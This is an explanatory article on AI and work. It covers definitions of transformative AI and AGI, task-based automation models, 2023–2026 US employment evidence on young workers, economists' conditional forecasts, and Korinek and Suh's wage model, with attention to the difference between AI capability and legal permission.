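# Transformative AI scenarios: from what AI can do to what it should be allowed to do

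## Transformative AI, AGI and the two questions a forecast can ask

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do all, or most, of the work people can do. The first term is defined by effects and the second by abilities, so either could in principle arrive without the other. Writers on the future of work often use the two terms interchangeably.

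Most forecasts about AI and work deal with capability, meaning what a system can do when given a task. Permission is a separate matter. It covers what law, contract or custom lets the system do, who has to supervise it, and who answers for the result. For example, a system might draft faultless wills and so have a lawyer's capability for that task. But if only licensed lawyers may practise law where it runs, it doesn't have permission to take on clients, and it can't answer for its work if someone contests a will.

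### Transformative AI

The usual definition of transformative AI comes from Holden Karnofsky, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), he defined it as AI that precipitates "a transition comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or ...".

Karnofsky admitted that this leaves a great deal to judgement, so he added a more detailed version with several ways to qualify. AI systems might do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that goes on to drive such a transition. They might perform the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, or that earned more than half of the world's wages, for about what it costs to employ people. Or an AI technology such as surveillance or autonomous weapons might drive the transition itself. The jobs test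 measures ability and cost, so the definition is not based purely on effects. But a system that lacks many human abilities could still qualify if it changes the world, for instance by speeding up one important branch of science.

Karnofsky's colleague Luke Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, later conceded that most people who came across the definition misunderstood it. One likely reason is that people also call AI transformative when they mean a change much smaller than the invention of farming. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) collects examples of this looser usage, including a Deloitte report on how AI was transforming finance and a 2018 White House claim that it was "quickly transforming American life".

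Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone distinguish three levels of transformative AI. All three require "practically irreversible change", meaning change that no group could undo even with the will, the knowledge and the money. Narrowly transformative AI changes one domain, as nuclear weapons changed warfare. Transformative AI changes most important parts of life, as electricity did. Radically transformative AI does that and also shifts measures of human welfare as drastically as the agricultural and industrial revolutions did. Karnofsky uses "transformative AI" for this third level, so the same term means a larger change in his writing than in theirs. Forecasts about the end of most paid work require his definition.

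The two texts also differ on whether permission matters, though neither frames it that way. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone grade AI by its potential, so a technology can qualify before anyone uses it. Karnofsky's main definition requires the transition to happen, so a thousand systems as good as the will-drafter would not qualify if nobody permitted their use. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone come close to this point when they discuss mass surveillance by AI. They considered it already feasible for anyone with enough money, but wrote that whether it would entrench authoritarian governments depended more on politics than on technology.

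### Three definitions of AGI

According to jasmi.news' *agi (disambiguation)*, a short history of the term, Ben Goertzel and Shane Legg coined and popularised "AGI" in 2002. Goertzel wanted a machine that could handle unfamiliar problems and had some understanding and control of itself. Over time, most definitions dropped the second requirement and focused on performance. The computer scientist Nils Nilsson, for example, proposed an employment test, which measures progress by the share of ordinary human jobs that machines can do acceptably.

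Three definitions of AGI matter most for what follows. OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) defines it as AI that can perform all the tasks humans can. The economist Daniel Susskind defines it as machines that can perform all economically useful tasks more productively than people.

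The differences between "most" and "all", and between "as well as" and "better than", matter when someone tries to apply these terms. A hypothetical small-town lawyer who only handles wills drafts documents and answers the phone, but also visits housebound clients, notices when a nephew is doing all the talking, and watches the client sign. One hypothetical machine, the desk system, beats every person at any work done through a screen or a phone, in law and every other field, but has no body. Another, the slow robot, can do everything a person can do, including home visits, but takes twice as long.

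| Definition of AGI | Desk system | Slow robot |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: outperforms people at most economically valuable work | Yes, if desk work makes up most of that value | No |
| Korinek and Suh: performs all tasks humans can perform | No | Yes |
| Susskind: performs all economically useful tasks more productively than people | No | No |

The definition of AGI can vary even within a single paper. Korinek and Suh give the definition above in their abstract, but a page later they describe AGI as AI that can perform all *cognitive* tasks at human level, a definition the desk system might meet. So a result about "AGI" means little unless the reader knows which definition it uses.

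Companies are no stricter in how they use the term AGI. In September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called the company's new model, GPT-6 Astra, the beginning of the AGI era, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026). When reporters asked whether the model heralded AGI, the answer was less certain: "I think it might be about this model." A few months earlier, chief executive Sam Altman had published new company principles that focus less on a future AGI and more on the present, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026). Some critics doubt that AGI is a meaningful threshold.

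None of the three definitions requires that a machine be allowed to do the work. A machine could do every part of a lawyer's job better than any lawyer, including home visits, and count as AGI under all three, even if licensing rules barred it from practicing law.

### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Economists who study automation usually start with tasks rather than whole jobs. Autor and Thompson (2026) write in *Beyond Job Displacement* that "every job is a bundle of tasks." A radiologist reads X-rays, talks to patients and manages staff, while a plumber fixes pipes, estimates costs and explains the problem to the customer. A task model is an economic model built on this idea.

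In the simplest version, an employer compares what it costs to have a person do each task in a job with what it costs to have a machine do it to the same standard, and gives the task to the cheaper of the two. Suppose drafting a will costs $300 in a lawyer's time or $3 in computing, while a home visit costs $200 by lawyer or $2,000 by robot. (The figures are made up.) The firm gives the drafting to the machine but keeps sending the lawyer on visits, even though the robot can make them.

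The lawyer still has a job, but a different one. Whether it pays better or worse depends on which tasks have been automated. Autor and Thompson compare accounting clerks with inventory clerks, who both did mostly routine work forty years ago, before computers took over much of it. Accounting clerks' wages then rose by 39% while their numbers fell by 32%. Inventory clerks' wages fell by 13% while their numbers grew by 175%. Software took over the accounting clerks' filing and arithmetic, leaving them the hard reconciliations, which fewer people can do. Inventory clerks were left with counting and stocking shelves, which almost anyone can do, because software took over the tricky tracking and pricing.

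Two occupations are a small sample, but Autor and Thompson also followed 303 US occupations from 1980 to 2018. When the expertise an occupation required rose by one standard deviation (a statistical measure of spread), its wages rose by 18%. A wills lawyer might get a pay rise if a machine took over the form-filling and left the family disputes, but would have reason to worry if it took over the expert drafting and left the driving.

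For years economists had a standard answer to the question of which tasks machines can do. In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) called a task routine if a machine could accomplish it by following explicit programmed rules. Checking the temperature of a steel finishing line is routine, but driving through city traffic isn't, because nobody could write down all the rules a driver follows. The paper quotes the philosopher Michael Polanyi: "We can know more than we can tell." On this view, computers would replace people in routine tasks and make people more productive in many of the others. The paper classed legal writing and medical diagnosis as non-routine.

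The distinction between routine and non-routine work fitted the data of its time fairly well. On a scale that sets the 1960 average at 50, non-routine interactive work such as managing and persuading had risen to about 62 by 1998, while routine cognitive work such as record-keeping had fallen to about 44. The paper's model could explain an estimated 60% of the shift in demand towards college-educated workers between 1970 and 1998.

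It failed because it described only one way of building machines, in which a programmer had to spell out every step. Tasks that nobody could spell out were out of reach. AI systems learn from examples instead, so nobody has to state what makes a will well drafted if a system can learn it from enough good ones. Autor and colleagues had allowed that the limit might be temporary. They wrote that non-routine cognitive tasks did not "(yet)" lend themselves to computers, and that the need for explicit instructions was "at present" a "binding constraint". In the 2026 essay, Autor and Thompson use that last phrase again, but in the past tense.

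In later models, the line between what machines can and cannot do can move. Korinek and Suh rank tasks by the computing power, or compute, that a machine needs to perform them. Walking over rough ground takes far more compute than adding up a column of figures, regardless of which one people find easier. Machines can perform the tasks that fall below a certain threshold of compute, and this threshold rises as technology improves. If it passes the most compute-intensive task humans can do, machines can perform every task that humans can.

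### What decides when machines can do everything

As long as AI's abilities have limits, a forecaster can ask which tasks AI can do, and the answer will differ from job to job. For a lawyer who writes wills, drafting is in danger and home visits aren't. Once the forecaster assumes AGI in the strict sense, AI can do every task of the lawyer, the plumber and the radiologist. That doesn't help predict who will do the work, so the forecaster has to ask what else decides it.

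People may keep doing work that a machine can do because the machine costs more. Some clients will also want to tell a human being why they are leaving the house to the younger daughter. Susskind sorts such reasons for leaving work to people into three limits, of economic efficiency, preference and morality. The law can also reserve work for people. In the example, only the law keeps the will-drafter from practising, and better drafting won't help because the drafting is already faultless.

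Some tasks in Korinek and Suh's model cannot be automated, and they offer two possible reasons. The tasks may be too complex for machines, or society may choose to reserve them for people, as it might with some of the work of priests, judges and lawmakers. The two cases are equivalent in the model because both kinds of task need human labour. But more computing power may eventually make it possible to automate a complex task, while it does nothing to remove a ban, which legislators can impose or lift quickly.

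Ownership determines who gets the money. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024) shows why with two formulas. In the industrial economy, output is *Y = A F(K, L)*, where *A* is technology, *K* is capital such as buildings and equipment, *L* is labour, and *F* is the rule that turns these inputs into output. Labour is the scarce input, so wages rise as technology and capital grow. With AGI and equally capable robots, the formula becomes *Y = A F(K, L + M)*, where *M* is machines, meaning AI compute and robots. *M* is added to *L* because a unit of machine can now replace a unit of labour exactly. People can build more machines without limit, so labour stops being scarce and loses its special value. The fee for the will still exists, but more and more of it goes to whoever owns the machine.

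The formula has no term for whether a machine is allowed to do a task. If the law requires a human signature on every will, *L* and *M* are not interchangeable for that task, however good the machine is.

### Scenarios and forecasts

A scenario describes what would follow if something happened, while a forecast estimates how likely it is to happen. Korinek's paper is explicitly a scenario. For its economic argument, it takes AGI "as given" and assumes that robots able to do any physical work come soon after. Autor and Thompson likewise describe two futures without putting odds on either. In one, new kinds of human expertise keep appearing, and in the other, machines strip human expertise of its economic value.

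In a 2016 post, Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years, by 2036, at 10% or more. Karnofsky called that view moderately robust, and was highly confident only that a thorough investigation would result in an estimate of 1% or more. Karnofsky based the forecast mostly on undocumented conversations, especially with three technical advisers who were also friends. One was Dario Amodei, now chief executive of Anthropic. Karnofsky warned that relying on such a small, unrepresentative group was risky. The forecast had little public evidence behind it, but people can check whether transformative AI arrives by 2036.

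Korinek and Suh mix the two questions. In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the pioneers of deep learning, guessed that AGI might be 5 to 20 years away. Korinek and Suh used the ends of that range as inputs, with full automation after 20 years in a "baseline" AGI scenario and after five in an "aggressive" one. The dates on the resulting curves therefore come from Hinton, who, as Korinek quotes him, offered them "without much confidence". The curves look very much like predictions, but the model can only show how wages would move if the dates were right.

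Turning a scenario into a forecast takes at least two numbers. Suppose someone gives AGI by 2044 a one in four chance, and thinks the wills lawyer would lose all paid work in half of the futures where that happens. The lawyer's chance of losing all paid work is then one in eight, plus the chance that it happens without AGI. The first number is a judgement about technology, while the second depends on clients, prices and whether legislators let machines practise law. An expert on neural networks may have no special insight into any of those.

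## US job data since 2023, and how economists' forecasts move when rapid AI progress is assumed

To study how AI has affected jobs so far, economists have to estimate what it can do in each occupation, then check whether the occupations where it can do more have changed. They call this estimate exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could perform or speed up, whether or not anyone uses it that way. Dominski, Boes and Lee (2026), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, built an exposure score that rises as AI improves and compared it with US job data up to June 2026. Their score is meant to measure what AI can do, but it also partly reflects what AI is allowed to do.

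### How the exposure score works

Dominski and colleagues started with O\*NET, a US government database that breaks occupations into 19,281 tasks. Many of these tasks mix several kinds of work. Preparing a tax return, for instance, involves reading documents, doing sums, talking to the client and authorising the return. So they used a language model to split each task into about five subtasks, 99,157 in total, and to estimate how much of the task's time each one takes.

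Three language models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, then rated every subtask at four stages of AI: pre-chatbot machine learning, chatbots, reasoning models, and agents that carry out long jobs by themselves. Dominski and colleagues date the last three stages from when each kind of system came into wide use at work: March 2023, January 2025 and January 2026. At each stage, the models estimated how much of the subtask's time AI could save (*A*) and whether AI could complete it to a professional standard without a person (*B*). They also assessed whether a person keeps an advantage (*C*) because the work needs physical presence, personal trust, institutional or legal authority, or an expert's unspoken judgement.

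The exposure score for a task is *E = [A + B + (100 − C)] / 3*, with each rating averaged over the subtasks according to the time they take. These are the ratings one of the models, Claude Haiku 4.5, gave the tax return at the agent stage:

| Subtask | Share of time | Time AI could save | AI could complete it alone | Person keeps an advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gather and review documents | 20% | 50% | Yes | No |
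| Compute income, deductions and credits | 25% | 60% | Yes | No |
| Enter the data | 20% | 70% | Yes | No |
| Review the return | 15% | 65% | Yes | No |
| Communicate with the client | 12% | 30% | No | Yes |
| Authorise the return | 8% | 35% | No | Yes |

On average, AI could save 55.1% of the time. It could complete 80% of the work alone, and a person keeps an advantage on 20%, leaving 80% where they have none. The score is the average of 55.1, 80 and 80, or 71.7. At the reasoning-model stage the score was 42.7, mostly because Claude judged that AI couldn't yet complete any of the six subtasks alone.

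Average exposure across all occupations rose from about 12 points before chatbots to 27, 36 and then 45 with agents. It rose most for computer programmers, by 65 points, and by only about 9 for dishwashers and roofers.

The scores are more reliable for ranking occupations than for measuring how much of a job AI can do. The three models largely agreed on which tasks were more exposed, but a fourth, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gave an average task score of 27 at the agent stage, compared with Claude's 47. Dominski and colleagues left DeepSeek's ratings out of the final score. The scores therefore support the claim that programmers' exposure rose more than roofers' much better than the claim that AI can do 45% of the average job. The study of job data needs only comparisons of the first kind. The scores also bear some relation to real use, since the rise in exposure accounts for about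 half of the variation across 141 occupations in how many workers report using generative AI.

High exposure could mean that AI will replace the workers or make them more productive. Dominski and colleagues had to look at employment to find out which.

### Fewer young workers in exposed jobs

They used the Current Population Survey, which covers about 60,000 US households a month and supplies the official unemployment rate. They compared the first half of 2023 with the first half of 2026, adjusting for the age, sex, race, education and region of each occupation's workers. The results are for each additional standard deviation of exposure, which is about 12 points, or roughly the gap between the average office job and the average computer job.

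Total employment did not detectably fall in the occupations whose exposure rose more. The central estimate is a relative fall of 1.9%, but the margin of error runs from a fall of nearly 5% to a rise of 1%. The number of workers under 30 fell by about 8%, with a margin of roughly 4% to 12%. The two results are compatible because people under 30 hold about a quarter of these jobs, so an 8% fall among them would by itself lower total employment by about 2%. Total employment may have fallen slightly, but the survey is too small to detect a loss of that size.

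The decline was about 10% for young workers without a bachelor's degree and about 3% for young graduates. The estimate for graduates is so imprecise that their decline may have been just as large, or there may have been none.

Office and administrative jobs employ 13% of young workers but account for 42% of the estimated decline. Customer service representatives alone account for about a quarter. Computer and mathematical jobs account for only 2%, even though their exposure rose the most, so the exposure ranking was a poor guide to where the decline occurred. Part of the estimate also comes from fields such as healthcare, where exposure rose little and the number of young workers held up or grew, which makes the exposed occupations look worse by comparison.

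Employers seem to have hired fewer young people rather than laid more of them off. The survey assigns unemployed people to the occupation of their last job, so a wave of layoffs in call centres would have raised unemployment among young call-centre workers, but it didn't rise. That figure doesn't include people whom call centres never hired.

Older graduates did better. The number of graduates aged 30 to 49 in exposed occupations rose by about 4.5%, though their unemployment rate also rose by about half a percentage point.

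### Did AI cause the decline?

Dominski and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the changes they found. Their data show who works in which occupation, but not which tasks people do or whether their employers use AI. Something else could have affected the same occupations at the same time.

To check for an existing trend, they ran the same comparison on the years before ChatGPT, from 2018–19 to 2021–22. Generative AI can't have caused a decline before employers had it, so any decline in this placebo test would point to a fault in the method. They found a fall of 0.7% among workers under 30, too small to distinguish from zero. They also worried that the models' 2026 task ratings were influenced by information about which jobs had already suffered. When they used two exposure measures from early 2023 instead, the decline was slightly larger.

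Remote work is a harder problem because it makes new recruits more difficult to train, and many of the jobs most exposed to AI can be done from home. In another 2026 study, Lambert and Schindler found that AI's apparent effect on hiring shrank to about zero once they accounted for remote work. When Dominski and colleagues adjusted for both the initial level of remote work and its change over the three years, their 8% estimate fell to about 5% and was only borderline significant.

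Three-year comparisons that end in 2025 show a decline of 3% to 5%, and only those that end in 2026 reach 8%. The larger decline is consistent with an effect from AI agents, which came into wide use at the start of 2026, but two quarters of data are too few to separate that effect from those of other events that winter.

Other evidence on young workers is mixed. Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, cites a 2025 payroll study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues that found a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations. Gan also cites a study of résumés that found junior employment fell by about 9% at firms recruiting people to integrate generative AI, mainly because those firms slowed their hiring. Gan's own test, using the Current Population Survey, found no effect on workers of entry age, but it could not observe hiring directly. Studies of Nordic administrative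 records have also found little effect on young workers.

Young people, especially those without degrees, appear to have found it harder to get into US clerical and customer service work. AI has probably contributed, but it is unclear how much. Employment has not collapsed in the way some people feared when ChatGPT came out.

### Legal authority inside an ability score

The human-advantage rating combines what AI is able to do with what it is allowed to do. A roofer keeps an advantage because AI can't climb a ladder, while an accountant may keep one because the law requires an accountant's signature.

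Dominski and colleagues defined institutional authority broadly, to include cases where the law requires a person, such as a doctor signing a diagnosis, and cases where people merely expect one, such as a member of the clergy conducting a ceremony. They told their raters that even if AI does all the underlying work, "a human must own the decision and bear the consequences".

The raters noted which kind of advantage applied to each subtask, but the score counts only whether one applied. The scoring appendix doesn't show how much of the advantage people keep at the agent stage comes from authority and how much from ability.

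The raters judged time savings and solo completion twice, once for the technology alone and once allowing for economic, regulatory and organisational obstacles. With the obstacles, the average task score at the agent stage falls from 55.4 to 43.6. The human-advantage rating is the same in both versions, so the other two ratings account for the whole drop, falling by an average of about 18 points each. This is only a partial clue to the effect of regulation, because the drop also reflects cost and outdated computer systems.

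Even the higher number partly reflects what AI agents are allowed to do, as well as what they are able to do. The raters worked from a description of agents that lists two kinds of limitation together: agents are unreliable over long chains of work, and they can't replace tasks requiring "professional licensure, legal authority, or fiduciary responsibility".

The tax return shows how this affects a score. Authorising the return takes 8% of the time, and Claude judged that people had the advantage there. If a new law let software authorise returns, and Claude changed both of its yes-or-no answers for that subtask, the task's score would rise from 71.7 to about 77 without any improvement in AI.

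This hardly matters for the job data, because the versions with and without obstacles rank tasks almost identically. But it matters a great deal for a forecast that assumes AGI. Such a forecast removes the advantages that rest on ability and leaves those that rest on authority, and the score doesn't show how much work depends on authority. Measured by time, the amount could be quite small, since subtasks whose whole point is a decision, such as approving a loan or issuing a ruling, take up only about 6% of task time in the database. But a tax preparer who spends 8% of their time authorising returns may keep their job because of that work.

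### Doing the work and answering for it

Gan distinguishes execution, which produces a first version of something, from evaluation, which decides whether that version is correct and fit for use. A lawyer executes when drafting a will and evaluates when judging whether the draft is safe to sign. Gan objects that most measures of AI exposure rank tasks by whether AI can do them and leave out what the human contributes once AI can produce the first version.

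In Gan's model, the human labour needed for each unit of a job's output is *H = es + (1 − e)r*. Here *e* is the share of the job's tasks that are execution, *s* is the human labour each execution task still needs, which falls as AI improves, and *r* is the part of evaluation that stays with people however capable AI becomes. Gan assumes that *r* is above zero, on the grounds that people can't fully delegate certification, liability and ownership of a judgement.

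In Gan's example, *s* starts at 1 and *r* is 0.5. If *s* falls by 10%, human labour falls by 7.5% in a job that is 60% execution and by 5.7% in one that is 40% execution. If AI were equally capable at both jobs' tasks, a ranking based on capability would rank the two jobs equally.

The model uses the same *r* for every occupation, but Gan warns that licensing and liability can make it vary. In a made-up example, two jobs are each half execution, AI is equally good at both, and only the rules on checking differ. In the first, the rules let firms automate nearly all the checking, so *r* is 0.1. In the second, a licensed person must do most of it, so *r* is 0.9. If AI took over execution entirely, the first job would keep about 9% of its human labour per unit of output and the second about 47%.

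Gan's evidence is weaker than the idea it is meant to support. Gan scored 19,265 O\*NET tasks for execution, and execution-heavy white-collar occupations have grown more slowly in every period since 2012, with no break after 2022. The score also adds little to what O\*NET's existing ratings of evaluation work already predict. The pattern looks like a long decline in execution-heavy office work, and it doesn't show that AI sped up that decline.

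The distinction also reveals a drawback of requiring people to check what machines produce. Suppose software can check a fifth of all drafts by itself and people have time for half of the rest, so that 60% get checked. If AI doubles the number of drafts but not the number of checkers, the share falls to 40%. A "human in the loop" rule, which requires a person to approve the machine's work, then either delays the work or leads people to approve drafts without checking them.

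Gan also suggests that people learn to evaluate work by doing it. A lawyer who has drafted a few hundred wills can recognise a bad one. If firms stop hiring juniors to draft, they may run short of people qualified to check the drafts, but only once those juniors would have become senior. Nobody has tested this prediction. The decline that Dominski and colleagues found is poor evidence for it, because people don't usually develop senior professional judgement in customer service.

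### What economists expect if AI progress is rapid

Job data can only show the effects of the AI that employers have had so far. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists for two sets of forecasts to find out what they expect from much better systems. One set was unconditional, meaning it took every possibility into account, and the other assumed a particular pace of AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, ran the survey with economists from several universities and the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago.

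Between October 2025 and February 2026, the team surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 "superforecasters" with excellent records of prediction, and 401 members of the public. The survey took about eight hours on average, and the economists earned $100 an hour.

The respondents read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI is "competing with the best human minds and workers" and can outdo them. No freelance software engineer, paralegal, bookkeeper or customer service agent can outperform it. Robots can wash the dishes in any home, and fix any plumbing problem that arises while they do so, faster and more reliably than most people. A capability counts only if it costs no more than a human professional and is about as reliable. The rapid scenario is close to OpenAI's definition of AGI, but not to stricter definitions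 that require AI to be able to do every task.

Karger and colleagues told respondents that the scenarios described capabilities and not adoption, and that regulation, social norms or slow integration could keep AI from doing everything it was capable of. The economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance on average. Their median forecasts were:

| | Around 2025 | 2030, unconditional | 2030, rapid progress | 2050, unconditional | 2050, rapid progress |
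|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual economic growth (five-year average) | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Adults working or looking for work | 62.6% | 61% | About 59% | 58.3% | 55% |
| Unemployment rate | 4% | 5% | 6% | 5% | 6% |
| Labour share (part of national income paid to workers) | 55.5% | 54.3% | 52% | 50% | 45% |
| Working hours assisted by generative AI | 3.4% | 10.1% | 24.2% | 40% | 62% |

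When economists assume rapid AI progress, their forecasts for 2050 show growth one percentage point higher and the share of adults in the labour force about three points lower. These changes are large, but the US has seen similar levels before. Its economy grew by about 4% a year between 1951 and 1973, and a similarly low share of adults worked before women entered the workforce in large numbers. Karger and colleagues compared the rapid scenario with the slow one and estimated that AI would account for around 10 million fewer people in the labour force by 2050. Forecast unemployment barely changes because it counts only people who are looking for work, and the economists apparently expect many people who lose work to stop looking.

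The AI experts' forecasts moved further. Under rapid progress, their median growth forecast for 2050 rose from 3% to 5.3%, and their labour force forecast fell from 60% to 54%.

The economists' forecasts for particular kinds of work are stranger. They expected white-collar jobs to make up about a fifth of the labour force in 2050 even after rapid AI progress, almost the same as today, although in that scenario AI outperforms every paralegal and bookkeeper by 2030. Their views on which occupations would grow by 2030 were also unrelated to a widely used AI exposure score. They may know something the score doesn't capture, or they may not have taken the scenario entirely seriously.

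The economists' written explanations support the first reading. To explain why very capable AI would add only modestly to growth, they most often cited slow and uneven adoption, giving the examples of electricity, cars and personal computers, which took decades to raise productivity. The last row of the table also supports this reading. Even if machines beat people at most tasks by 2030, the economists expected generative AI to assist with only about a quarter of working hours that year.

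### How far to trust the conditional numbers

The forecasts behind these medians are very uncertain. Karger and colleagues pooled the economists' full range of predictions for labour force participation in 2050 under rapid progress, and the middle 80% ran from about 45% to 65% of adults. The top of that range is higher than today's figure, while the bottom would mean tens of millions of people leaving work.

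The labour force medians also come from a small sample of 60 economists. Karger and colleagues gave extra weight to the senior and North American economists, who were underrepresented. Without the weights, the 2050 forecast under rapid progress is 58% rather than 55%. That three-point difference is about as large as the effect of assuming rapid progress.

The survey is more useful for showing where economists disagree. Karger and colleagues broke down the variation in the forecasts and found that economists disagreed far more about how a given amount of AI progress would affect the economy than about how fast AI would improve. For growth in 2030, disagreement about effects within a given scenario made up 16% of the total variation, while disagreement about which scenario would happen made up 0.3%. Most of the rest was each economist's own uncertainty.

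That contrast is probably overstated. The calculation merges the slow and moderate scenarios, so a disagreement about which of those is coming can look like a disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues also acknowledge that respondents may have imagined different AI systems when they read the same description. Still, the gap is so wide that economists would probably disagree about much of AI's effect on jobs even if they agreed on how good AI will be.

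A forecast that assumes rapid AI progress can't show that AI would cause the predicted changes, because a world with rapid progress would also differ from a slower one in other ways, perhaps in its politics or investment. If progress turns out to be moderate, the rapid-progress forecasts can never be checked. The scenario also describes AI only through the end of 2030, so each economist had to make their own assumptions about the next two decades to forecast 2050.

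The respondents also had to make their own assumptions about what AI would be allowed to do. One economist might expect legislators to reserve legal work for lawyers, while another might expect law firms to take 20 years to replace their software. Both could give the same figure for 2030 but would need to revise it for different reasons. Distinguishing their views would require another question, about what happens if AI can do the work and the law allows it.

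## Korinek and Suh's model of wages on the way to full automation

The economists whom Karger and colleagues surveyed had to guess how employers and legislators would react to better AI. Korinek and Suh avoid that guesswork in their main model by assuming that machines take over a task once they can do it and people have built enough of them. They also assume that no law prevents this and no customers object to it.

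Wages then depend on a race between automation, meaning growth in the share of tasks that machines can do, and capital accumulation, meaning growth in the number of machines. More machines help workers as long as some tasks need a person, because each new machine adds to the demand for people to do those tasks. Workers lose out when machines can do most kinds of work but there are too few machines to do it all, because some people then have to do the same work as machines for the same pay.

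### Tasks, machines and output

Korinek and Suh divide work into much smaller pieces than the O\*NET database does. Teaching economics is one task in O\*NET, but they split it into recalling theories, preparing slides, reading the students' faces and so on. They rank these "atomistic" tasks by complexity, measured in compute. Total output is

*Y = A [ ∫ y(i)^((σ − 1)/σ) dΦ(i) ]^(σ/(σ − 1))*

- *Y* is output, and *A* is the general level of technology.
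- *i* is the complexity of a task, and *y(i)* is how much of that task people and machines do between them.
- *Φ(i)* is the share of all tasks whose complexity is *i* or less. The integral over *dΦ(i)* adds up the contributions of all the tasks.
- *σ* is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another.

Korinek and Suh assume that *σ* is below 1, so tasks are complements. A restaurant, for example, can't make up for having no cooks by hiring more waiters. In the limit as *σ* approaches zero, production needs all tasks in fixed proportions.

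Who can do a task depends on its complexity:

- *y(i) = k(i) + ℓ(i)* if *i* is below *I*
- *y(i) = ℓ(i)* if *i* is at or above *I*

Here *k(i)* and *ℓ(i)* are the capital and labour assigned to the task, and *I* is the limit of what machines can do. A unit of capital does as much as a unit of labour on tasks below the limit and nothing on tasks above it, so *Φ(I)* is the share of tasks that machines can do at any given time. The limit rises at a constant rate *g*, modelled on Moore's law, the observation that the performance of computer chips doubles about every two years.

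The economy has *K* units of capital and *L* units of labour. *K* grows only when people save some of their output and turn it into new machines, so a rise in *I* can make a task automatable long before there are enough machines to do it.

### An illustration with 100 workers

This example is simplified and is not one of Korinek and Suh's simulations. Production needs all tasks in fixed proportions, technology *A* equals 1, and each worker or machine does one unit of any task open to it. There are 100 workers and 400 machines.

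Suppose machines can do half of all tasks. The 100 workers all move to the other half, where they can do enough work for 200 units of output. The machines could support more output, but extra machine work is worthless without the human work that goes with it. Only 100 of the 400 machines are needed, so machine owners compete to rent theirs out and the rent falls to zero. The workers get all the output, 2 units each.

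If machines can do 75% of tasks, the workers concentrate on the remaining quarter and output doubles to 400. As long as labour is scarce, the wage is 1/(1 − *Φ*), where *Φ* is the share of tasks that machines can do.

| Share of tasks machines can do | Output | Wage per worker | Earnings per machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 200 | 2 | 0 |
| 75% | 400 | 4 | 0 |
| 79% | 476 | 4.76 | 0 |
| 81% | 500 | 1 | 1 |
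| 90% | 500 | 1 | 1 |

At 80%, all 400 machines are busy. Past that point, the machines can't handle all the automated tasks, so some people go back to doing them. At 90%, for example, 50 workers do the tasks that still need a person and the other 50 work alongside the machines. A worker in the second group produces no more than a machine, and so can't earn more than a machine does. Workers in the first group can't earn more either, because workers in the second group would compete for their jobs. Everyone's wage drops to 1, even though a tenth of the tasks still need people.

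Output doesn't fall when wages drop, but the amount workers receive falls from almost all of the 500 units to 100. With 900 machines instead of 400, the wage would climb almost to 10 before dropping at 90%.

Wages fall so steeply because tasks are combined in fixed proportions. When Korinek and Suh allow some substitution between tasks, wages start to fall earlier and fall more gradually. In one of their examples, with ten times as much capital as labour and *σ* at 0.2, wages peak when machines can do about 83% of tasks and have fallen by about 85% by the time machines can do 91%. The point at which labour stops being scarce depends only on the amount of capital per worker, not on *σ*.

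In both versions, automation with a fixed stock of capital first raises wages and then lowers them. Some evidence suggests that rich countries are still in the first phase. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, estimated that further automation in the United States and eleven other industrialised countries should raise wages even as it lowers the labour share. They attribute 16% of US real wage growth between 1954 and 2019 to the fall in the labour share. But these estimates don't show how far away the peak in wages is. In the illustration, automation is still raising wages at 79%.

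### The race between automation and capital

In the illustration, people can avoid the drop by building more machines. Korinek and Suh show that labour stays scarce as long as

*K/L > Φ(I) / (1 − Φ(I))*

The left side is the number of machines per worker, and the right side is the number needed to keep people out of competition with machines. When machines can do 80% of tasks, the economy needs more than 4 machines per worker. At 90% it needs more than 9, at 95% more than 19, and at 99% more than 99, while at 100% no number is enough.

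Whether labour stays scarce as automation advances depends on how many very complex tasks there are. Korinek and Suh first suppose that human work has no maximum complexity, so some tasks always remain above the limit of what machines can do. They use a Pareto distribution, in which the share of tasks left to people shrinks at a constant rate of *λg* a year, where *g* is the growth rate of the limit and *λ* is how quickly tasks thin out as complexity increases. Once few tasks are left to people, the number of machines per worker needed to keep labour scarce also grows at about *λg* a year, so labour stays scarce in the long run only if capital grows faster than that.

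The long-run growth rate of capital in the model is *(A − ρ − δ)/η*. When machines do nearly everything, a unit of capital produces about *A* units of output a year. The incentive to save is *A* minus both *ρ*, people's impatience to consume now rather than later, and *δ*, the share of capital that wears out each year. Dividing by *η* accounts for people's reluctance to let consumption vary much over time. With Korinek and Suh's values, the growth rate is (0.5 − 0.04 − 0.1)/2, or 18% a year.

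These growth rates give the first of the model's three outcomes, in which wages rise forever. With *σ* at 0.5, as in their main simulations, wages grow by 2% a year in the long run if the share of tasks left to people shrinks by 1% a year. Wages grow faster as automation speeds up, until the share shrinks by 9% a year and wages grow by 18%. Beyond that, capital grows too slowly to keep up with automation, and wage growth slows. If the share shrinks by 12% a year, wages also grow by 12%. If it shrinks by more than 18% a year, wages fall to the level of a machine's earnings and stay there.

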